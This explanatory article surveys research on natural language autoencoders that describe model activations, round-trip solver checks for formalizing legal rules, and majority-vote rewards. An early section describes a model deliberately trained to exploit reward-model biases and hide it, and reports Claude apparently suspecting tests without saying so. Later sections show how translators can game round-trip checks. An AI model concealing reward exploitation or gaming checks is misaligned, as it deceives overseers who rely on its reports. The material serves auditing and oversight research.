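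Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B on facts it had trouble reporting: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked each question in 32 wordings, giving the model either the text or descriptions of its own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Its activations evidently contained information that it did not use when answering questions about the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, inferred the same facts far more accurately from the text alone.

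In a harder test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive behind a model's habits. The researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented scientific paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the systems that score AI outputs during training. They then taught the model to exploit many of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the paper listed a preference for chocolate.

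The auditor had no access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to write a recipe with chocolate, and the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned "known reward model biases". The NLA's own training text did not include the invented paper, but both halves of the NLA started as copies of the misaligned model, so their weights may have contained knowledge of the paper.

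Most audits still failed. The results also depended on the layer, since the text from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them. When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and adding the NLA did not help.

The descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. They contained signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, these signs became less frequent or stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a state representing how artificial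 a prompt looks would change in the same way. The result shows that the descriptions track something related to testing, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

### Editing the text to change the behavior

The reconstructor translates from English into activations, which is the direction a builder would need for giving a model a goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to change what Claude wrote. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then did the following:

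1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description.
2. They used the reconstructor to turn both the original and the edited description into activations.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second.
4. They scaled the difference and added it to Claude's activation at the line break.

About half the time, the second line now ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

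This edit might just have made Claude more likely to write words related to mice. A second experiment makes that explanation less plausible. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and Claude usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, though the edit did not mention a particular number. The setup was fragile and did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

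Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits identify a state that affects the output. But they argue that the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer, rather than the belief the description suggests.

Both experiments added the difference between two reconstructions to the original activation. In the rabbit experiment, the researchers also tried replacing the activation with a reconstruction of the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. For Opus, the reconstructor could translate a change in a description well enough to influence the model, but not a whole description.

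### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start supplies the English, so it may also determine how much of it is true. An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, tested this by changing Claude's instructions.

In one version, every description in the warm start ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this statement completely in fewer than 100 iterations, about an eighth of the training. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, and mentions of the city fell to 9% of outputs after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that did not help the reconstructor left less room for others.

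In another version, Claude wrote descriptions that were related to the text but false. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the verbalizer's descriptions into separate claims and checked them against the text, giving partial credit. The experimenters called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, because they could not check whether it was true of the model's computation.

| Measure | Ordinary warm start | Warm start on false descriptions |
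|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The pair that started on false descriptions nearly caught up in FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites this result as evidence that a high reconstruction score does not guarantee text that people can take at face value. Even in the ordinary pair, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.61 to 0.70 while the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

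One possible explanation is that a few true details are enough for the reconstructor. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. Another pair reached an FVE of 0.67 after a warm start that used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token. This fits Bazzani and Mossing's finding that a reconstructor can do most of the reconstruction with just 12 tokens.

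The false claims may also carry information. One text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, and Claude's description falsely traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. If similar texts lead Claude to make similar false claims, the reconstructor can learn what those claims stand for. The experiment did not establish how much each explanation contributes.

Qwen2.5-7B is much smaller than Claude, and the experiment used only a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's training run on Qwen. But the experiment shows that the reward can remove useless content from the warm start without correcting false content. Whether the final text is mostly true of its subject depends heavily on the warm-start examples.

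### Better reconstruction, less reliable text

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. In separate evaluations, a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered questions using only the description, compared the description's claims with the original text, and looked for writing defects such as repetition or contradiction.

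The descriptions became more useful during training. For example, the judge became better at distinguishing texts that share a topic but differ in the relevant detail, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Lek and colleagues compared the probability the judge gave to the correct answer when it had the right description and when it had the description of the other text. The gap roughly doubled, mostly because the wrong description misled the judge more, and to a lesser extent because the right description helped more.

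At the same time, the descriptions became less reliable. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models had the same problem. Their descriptions let the judge pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, but more than 75% of their checkable claims were unsupported or contradicted.

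One text explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they convey that the text has just given a person's real name, and "Gellell" even looks a little like "Grizzell". A reconstructor can use such cues, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the name is correct.

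### What the average leaves out

Lek and colleagues also identify information that the usual reward ignores. The reconstructor has to answer with a single activation, even if the description fits several. Its best answer points in the direction of their average, and its lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit the description, weighted by how likely each one is. A description that rules out some activations without changing this average earns no extra reward.

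Their example has four equally likely activations, each an arrow of length 1 pointing right, left, up or down. The table adds the description "right or up" for comparison.

| Description | Activations that still fit | Information gained | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 4 | 0 bits | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | 2 | 1 bit | 2 |
| "Right or up" | 2 | 1 bit | 0.59 |
| "Right" | 1 | 2 bits | 0 |

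"Horizontal" and "right or up" each narrow four directions to two. Right and left average to zero, so "horizontal" helps the reconstructor no more than having no description. Right and up average to a direction halfway between them, which is a fairly close guess for either. The reward is therefore higher for a description whose remaining possibilities lie close together than for an equally informative one whose possibilities lie far apart.

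In Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, the reconstructor instead receives the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and it has to predict the noise. If the noisy arrow lies about midway between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps because it rules out up. The reward depends on how accurately the reconstructor predicts the noise, summed over many noise levels. The description is unnecessary when there is almost no noise, and the task goes back to guessing the average when the input is almost all noise. Most of the useful signal comes from the levels in between.

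This reward is closely related to the likelihood comparer in dual learning. Apart from a term that does not depend on the description, it is a lower bound on the log-probability of the original activation given the description. In the example, "horizontal" receives a reward about log 2 higher than an empty description does, which corresponds to the one bit of information it provides.

The next table compares Flow-NLA with the usual reward after training. The classification score is the judge's accuracy on questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, when the judge sees only the description.

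| Model and reward | Classification | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual reward | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, usual reward | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, usual reward | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

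Flow-NLA kept the useful information and reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims by 9 to 17 percentage points, though that share was still well over half. It mostly prevented training from making the descriptions less accurate than they were after the warm start. On another test, predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it did slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma.

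The argument about averages does not fully explain this improvement. It shows that the usual reward misses some information, but not that this makes the verbalizer invent names. The reward's formula was also not the only change, since Flow-NLA scored descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the current one. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may also favor false wording, because it still measures how well text predicts an activation.

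### Themes and details

These experiments disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes descriptions less accurate.

| Experiment | Model | Judge | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | Claude Haiku 4.5 in the detailed analysis | Rate of false claims roughly flat |
| Experiment with false warm starts, ordinary version | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% |
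| Lek and colleagues, usual reward | Three open models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Unsupported claims, and the share of text they occupy, rose by up to 11 points |

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect their results. The Claude models are much more capable than the open ones. For the warm start, Lek and colleagues used descriptions written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rather than Claude. Their judging also excluded predictions about what the text would contain next, which make up a good part of many descriptions. Nobody has scored all of these NLAs with the same judge and the same definition of a claim.

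How often a claim was true depended heavily on its type. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. One description correctly identified the subject as Korean historical records but mentioned a specific source that did not appear in the text. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the ordinary Qwen NLA (0.61 against 0.70), but its claims were true much more often.

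An NLA can therefore be useful but unreliable. Readers need only the gist of a description to answer a question about topic, language or tense, and even a false detail may point to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false but related claims hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more often correct. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any findings by other methods.

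The details of a goal often matter most. "Every alarm must bring a guard" and "one guard must come to every alarm" have the same theme but are different goals. Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions let a reader make distinctions about this fine. Each test had one true statement about a conversation and up to eight false ones, which changed one or two points, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A language model had to pick the true statement using an NLA's description of one activation from near the end of the conversation.

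Some false statements are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge descriptions of other conversations to set a baseline. The score is the share of the gap between that baseline and a perfect result that the right description closed. It was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When given the conversation itself, the judge scored between 92% and 100%. The descriptions were much better for telling which of several conversations a statement was about. On that task, the methods using Qwen's descriptions or activations scored between 58% and 74%.

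Private codes, meaning wording that only the reconstructor could interpret, did not explain the missing details. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, scored only 19% for Gemma when asked for a general description, which suggests that the difficulty is not unique to round-trip training. Part of the difficulty may be that a single activation doesn't contain every detail of a conversation.

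### Training longer, and rewarding facts

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) measured how useful the descriptions were in several ways over 500 iterations of training on Qwen3-8B. The descriptions improved greatly on every measure in the first 100 iterations. After that, they kept getting better at revealing a word that a model had learned to conceal, but got worse at indicating when a book was written and which technique the model had used on a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may have lost information useful to an auditor and gained information that helped the reconstructor more.

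For a second reward, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text that produced the activation and with several possible continuations, rewarding accurate claims and penalizing false ones. As in FormaRL, the judge reads both sides, but here it sees the source text instead of the activation itself.

When this reward was used throughout training, false claims became less common mainly because the descriptions became vague. One text announced a Korean Language Program event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University Chicago. The NLA trained with the factual reward described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be false but also less informative.

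Using the factual reward only for the last 50 iterations worked better. It substantially increased the accuracy of checkable claims, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. Most other abilities did not get noticeably worse, though the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations.

### Claims about the model itself

The factual reward neither credits nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, because the judge cannot check them. The evidence about accuracy has the same gap, since almost all of it comes from claims about texts. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and attributes the state to a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the apologetic words alone. The claim about a decision,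 which is the part an auditor cares about, could then be false without affecting the reward.

Denamganaï tested one claim of this kind by putting hints in multiple-choice questions and asking whether a hint had caused the model's answer. Rerunning the model without the hint provided the correct label. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges using them recovered little information about its influence.

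In Bazzani and Mossing's version of the test, performance stopped improving after 100 iterations, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest this may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite an experiment in which predictions of whether changing a prompt would change a model's behavior were no better with NLAs than with the transcript alone. Denamganaï's classifier found information in the activations that the descriptions left out, which is evidence against a lack of information being the explanation for the two models in that study.

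## Comparing two formal versions with a solver

In the round trips described so far, the comparer could only estimate how closely two texts or activations matched, so an error as serious as a wrong dose could cost little reward. If the target is a formal language, the comparison can be exact. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, extend the round trip by one translation:

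1. Formalize the English rule.
2. Translate the formula back into English without looking at the original rule.
3. Formalize that English without looking at the first formula.
4. Have a solver decide whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

The solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If it finds one, it can return it as a counterexample. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent, however differently they are written. Z3, the solver in this study, settled every comparison in under a second. No program can decide whether any two formulas are equivalent in first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is", but failures can be rare in practice. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.66% of its comparisons timed out.

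Both formulas must be valid before a solver can compare them, which is an obstacle in some languages. *ITPEval* (2026) made the same three translations with theorem provers, and only about 11% of the Lean outputs, pooled across five models, passed Lean's own checks at either formalization step. The formulas must also share a vocabulary, because a solver treats predicate names as arbitrary symbols and would not connect "signals" with "uses_turn_signal". Amrollahi and colleagues therefore gave the models a fixed list of close to 200 predicates for each area of law. They drafted part of each list by hand, had a language model extend it, and corrected the result. Writing these lists is a small version of the first translation that Wentworth said people must do themselves.

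### A traffic rule with an exception

The table shows two faulty round trips for the rule "A vehicle must stop at a red light unless an officer waves it through."

| Step | The back-translation is wrong | The first formula is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First formula | If the light is red and no officer waves the vehicle through, it stops. | If the light is red, the vehicle stops. |
| Back-translation | "A vehicle stops at a red light only when no officer waves it through." | "A vehicle must stop at a red light." |
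| Second formula | If the light is red and the vehicle stops, no officer waves it through. | If the light is red, the vehicle stops. |
| Solver's verdict | Not equivalent | Equivalent |

In the first case, a possible counterexample is a vehicle that runs a red light with no officer in sight, which breaks the first formula but not the second. The check catches a real error but also rejects a good translation, because the first formula was correct. In the second case, the exception disappeared at the start, so the wrong formula passes.

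The solver never compares either formula with the original rule. If the back-translation and the second formalization are accurate, the second formula will match the first even if the first was wrong.

The check can still detect a mistake in the first formula if the translator repeats it. Suppose the translator always confuses left and right, but the back-translator is accurate. "Turn left" becomes a formula for turning right, which comes back as "turn right" and then becomes a formula for turning left. The two formulas differ, so the check fails. If the translator instead always drops exceptions, the check passes, because the second translation has no exception to drop. In general, a consistent mistake passes if making it twice has the same effect as making it once. Another example is turning "every alarm must bring a guard" into a formula about one guard who comes to every alarm.

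Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured how often such checks miss errors. They made single changes to correct formulas, such as reversing an implication or deleting a condition, and had small language models from 2024 translate the formulas into English and back. On two sets of simple sentences, the solver accepted over 90% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22% and 16% of the altered ones. On a set of longer sentences, it rejected about 99% of both the correct and the altered formulas, so the check was useless there.

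Comparing the English is inexact but can work better. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) proposes checking clause by clause that nothing is missing or added. In Clark and Katz's version of this check, a model compared the original sentence with the back-translation. On one set of simple sentences, it accepted 97.7% of the correct formulas and rejected 97.6% of the altered ones. On the other set, it accepted 53.0% of the correct formulas and rejected 86.3% of the altered ones.

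### Repairing translations of Texas law

Amrollahi and colleagues tested their method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model did all three translations itself, with no memory between them. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed the equivalence check at first.

The researchers then allowed up to three rounds of repair for each failure. Their method uses a language model to identify which of the three translations went wrong, repairs that one, and redoes any that come after it. They compared this with repairing a translation chosen at random and with starting again from the original rule. The table shows the share of rules that passed.

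| Rules and translator | No repair | Random choice | Starting again | Translator diagnoses | Claude diagnoses for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | – |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | – |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

With Claude, diagnosis gave the highest pass rates and used the fewest model calls, but its lead over starting again on wildlife rules disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. With GPT-5.2, diagnosis did worse than starting again and used more model calls. On wildlife rules, it used 26.4 calls per repair, compared with 11.6 for starting again.

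GPT-5.2 located the error in the first formalization in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic and 97% for wildlife. Repairing that formalization means redoing both later translations, so the method became an inefficient way of starting again. The model chose the first formalization so often largely because the prompt told it to check the translations in order and stop at the first mismatch. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to consider all three together, the share of first-round diagnoses that located the error in the first formalization fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. Most of the difference shifted to the second formalization. This test repeated only the diagnoses, not the repairs, so it doesn't show that the new diagnoses were more accurate.

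Claude spread its diagnoses more evenly under the original prompt. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures and GPT-5.2 still did the translating and repairing, pass rates rose to the highest in the study. The number of calls per repair fell to 7.9 for traffic and 6.1 for wildlife.

The rising pass rates don't show that the formulas improved as much. Only a repair to the first formalization changes the formula that someone would use. When Claude diagnosed its own failures, it blamed one of the later translations about three quarters of the time for traffic and two thirds of the time for wildlife. Repairing a later translation changes the check but not the formula. That is the right response if the formula was already correct, but extra attempts also give a wrong formula more chances to pass.

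For each of 26 rules, there was at least one model with which no repair method worked. Some of these rules needed a predicate that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions or a numerical limit that depended on something else. Exceptions also caused failures, much as in the red-light example. The back-translation restated the exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then reversed its meaning.

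### How much a pass says about meaning

To see whether passing rules had kept their meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They gave it each original rule and its back-translation, and counted the rule as drifted if the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory. Across all repair experiments, 16.2% of the equivalent rules had drifted, compared with 28.7% of the rest. Before any repair the figures were 15.1% and 24.1%, so the repairs did not create the gap.

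This is weaker evidence than it looks. The pooled figures cover 14 combinations of rules, models and repair methods, so each rule appears in them about seven times. Amrollahi and colleagues also chose the two categories because these were the ones that clearly separated failing rules from passing ones, so part of the gap results from that choice.

The measure also leaves out the categories that a dropped condition would most likely fall into. A rule becomes weaker if it loses a requirement and stricter if it loses an exception. The model classified 10.7% of passing rules and 9.7% of failing rules as weakened, and 21.7% of passing rules and 15.5% of failing rules as strengthened. Amrollahi and colleagues attribute the high rate of strengthening to wordy back-translations, which the model misclassifies as stricter rules. Whatever the cause, the drift figures provide little information about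 the error that the solver is most likely to miss.

One of the researchers judged whether 25 of Claude's formulas were faithful, without knowing the solver's results. Thirteen of the 14 passing formulas were faithful, as were eight of the 11 failing ones, and the other four each had one detail wrong. Passing formulas were faithful more often, as expected, but the difference could easily be chance. If the sample is typical, most of the formulas that failed were faithful. The researcher and Claude agreed on which translation had gone wrong in seven of the 11 failures.

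### Using the verdict as a reward

Amrollahi and colleagues repair individual outputs and do not train a model. The solver's result would be attractive as a reward for a forward translator because it is fast to compute, doesn't penalize an equivalent formula for being written differently, and replaces the learned comparer that a translator might exploit.

But training would favor the translations that pass the round trip most often. If translations of the red-light rule passed six times in ten with the exception and nine times in ten without it, GRPO would teach the translator to drop exceptions. The translator could score even higher by writing the same simple formula for every rule. That would earn full reward here, whereas using one phrase for everything in the valve example earned the lowest reward, because the comparer looked at the original goal. A builder would therefore need a second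 reward that compares the result with the source, such as the verdict of a judge that reads both.

If a frozen, accurate model produced the second formalization, a translator could swap left and right undetected, because that model would faithfully formalize the swapped instruction. Using the model being trained instead would expose the swap, but not a dropped exception.

Solver-based rewards can help even when they test very little. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) used GRPO to train a translator from engineering requirements to linear temporal logic, which can express ideas such as "always" and "eventually". A formula earned reward if it could be parsed and a solver found that it could be satisfied but was not true in every case. It lost reward if it needed repairs. After training, 86% of the outputs passed the solver's tests, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference translation.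 Still, without this training the share of equivalent outputs was more than 30% lower in relative terms. *Re:Form* (2025) uses a stronger reward for program specifications, based on verifying that the output is at least as strong as a correct specification, but this requires a reference.

### Other pairs to compare

A solver is more useful when one of the two formulas is derived independently from the source. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks programs that come with an English description and a formal specification. In one of its six checks, GPT-4 writes a new specification from the description, and a verifier must prove it equivalent to the existing one. If the existing specification lacks a condition, the new one will probably include it.

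Sun and colleagues tried this on 60 small textbook programs. When they weakened only the specification, this check rejected all 60 programs, even when GPT-4 had ten attempts at each. In another check, GPT-4 turned the specification into English and compared the result with the description. That check rejected only 13 because GPT-4 often overlooked omissions. With ten attempts, the six checks together accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of 240 corrupted versions. Formalizing the source twice can still fail when translators share errors, because both attempts may lose the same condition.

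*Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses equivalence to choose among ten formalizations of the same statement. Automated provers group the equivalent ones, and a candidate scores higher if its group is large and its back-translation resembles the original. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 37.5% to 45.3% on the MATH problem set and from 32.9% to 43.6% on miniF2F.

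Any two theorems are logically equivalent, because both are always true, so the usual equivalence test can equate unrelated mathematical statements. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of multiplying 0.666… by 6, where provers treat a correct formalization as equivalent to "4 = 4". The paper proposes a stricter test that also preserves the roles of a statement's parts. Equating unrelated statements is less of a problem for traffic rules and most other goals, because people can either follow or break them.

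Karia and colleagues reverse the round trip. They generate a formula, have a model translate it into English and back, and check the result against the formula they started with. Here the starting formula is its own reference. A wrong English translation passes only if a second mistake cancels it, which happens with probability

(1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ₐ)*p*ₕ

where *p*ᵢ is the chance that the English is accurate, *p*ₐ the chance of formalizing that English correctly, and *p*ₕ the chance that wrong English still leads back to an equivalent formula. If each translation is wrong 10% of the time and *p*ₕ is 5%, this is one case in 2,000. But for a model that swaps "left" and "right" in both directions, every factor is 1 on sentences that contain those words. The method could supply rewards for a forward translator, because the correct formula is known. The translator would, however, be learning from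 English that a model wrote to describe formulas, which may differ from the way people state their goals.

Clark and Katz check translations without a language model. Their system derives formulas from the source sentence with a hand-built grammar of English, and a solver tests whether the proposed translation is equivalent to any of them. It rejected every altered formula in the experiments described above. But it handles only a restricted form of English and needs conventions for each domain, and it gave no verdict on 22% of the correct formulas in one set. It also accepts every reading that the grammar allows. For "every student saw a teacher", that includes the reading in which all the students saw the same teacher. A builder who wants a guard for each alarm would therefore still have to rule out the reading in which the same guard covers every alarm.

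### Checks on related inputs

A solver can also compare the translations of different but related goals. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. They may not know the correct output for either input, but they know how the two outputs should be related.

One such check translates a goal and its negation. "Every alarm must bring a guard" and "some alarm brings no guard" should produce formulas that contradict each other. The wrong translation, in which a single guard comes to every alarm, passes this test because that guard leaves no alarm unanswered. A stricter test also requires that in every situation one of the two formulas be true. The wrong translation fails this test when each alarm brings a different guard. Both formulas are then false, because no single guard comes to every alarm and no alarm goes unanswered.

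Another check could catch the dropped exception in the traffic rule. A builder deletes "unless an officer waves it through" from the English and translates the shortened rule. If the new formula is equivalent to the old one, the translator dropped the exception the first time. *MeTMaP* (2024) uses similar edits to test systems that search for matching text, changing or deleting single words so that the new sentence contradicts the original.

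Rewording a statement, unlike deleting part of it, should leave its translation equivalent. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) applies 60 rewriting rules to the wording of theorems and tests whether the Lean translations before and after are equivalent. A reward would need both rewording and deletion tests, since a translator that writes the same formula for everything passes all the rewording tests and fails all the deletion tests.

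When a pair fails, at least one of the two translations is wrong, but the test doesn't identify which, so a reward that penalizes both will sometimes penalize a correct translation. A translator that consistently swaps "left" and "right" passes every test in this group, because the swap doesn't change which goals contradict, imply or match one another.

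## Asking several translators: votes, independence and peer prediction

A translator that always swaps "left" and "right" is consistent with itself, but it will disagree with a second translator that doesn't swap them. A builder can therefore have several translators translate the same goal without seeing one another's answers. Each earns a reward of 1 if its translation matches the majority's, or its partner's if there are only two, and 0 otherwise. The translators can be different models or repeated samples from one model. The builder needs a way to tell whether two translations mean the same thing. If the translations are formulas, a solver can check this.

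### Three translators and a shared mistake

If three translators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of goals, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of goals.

Now suppose all three translators make the same mistake on 15% of goals and otherwise err independently. Each is still right on 80% of all goals, so each errs on about 5.9% of the rest. In the table, three wrong translations of a goal always count as matching.

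| | Independent mistakes | Same mistake on 15% of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Each translator is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| All three agree | 52% | 86% |
| Unanimous translations that are right | 98.5% | 82.5% |

The translators in the second column agree far more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a translation is correct. Five independent translators would raise the majority's accuracy to 94.2%, but with the shared mistake, no number of translators could raise it above 85%.

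### How often separate attempts fail together

Engineers relied on mistakes being independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding when to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

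Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

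About half of the faults involved more than one program. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, using the angle at one of them. The points lie on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch individual slips but miss mistakes that come from common misconceptions.

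At most eight of the 27 programs failed on the same input, so a vote among all of them would always have been right, though real systems can rarely afford so many. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused these critics of misdescribing it.

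Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement above the random rate is unsurprising because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but these tempting mistakes can mislead a vote.

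More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. Part of this may come from errors in the answer keys, since good models would agree with one another and not with a faulty key. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

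Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

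### A vote as the training reward

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a vote as the reward for training a single model. For each problem, the model writes 64 answers and the most common one becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the answers, with a reward of 1 for each that matches the label. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test problems, without the correct answers.

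The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its single answers became more accurate than the original model's majority votes. But on graduate-level science questions its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The model improved even though many labels were wrong. On AIME 2024, the label was right for only 37% of problems at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers. When the label was wrong, most wrong answers still differed from it and correctly earned 0.

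Unlike a mathematics problem, which has many possible wrong answers, a goal may have only one plausible mistranslation. Suppose a model translates "every alarm must bring a guard" eight times.

| Translation | Times written | Correct reward | Vote reward | Advantage from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alarm has a guard (correct) | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |
| One guard comes to every alarm (wrong) | 5 | 0 | 1 | +0.77 |

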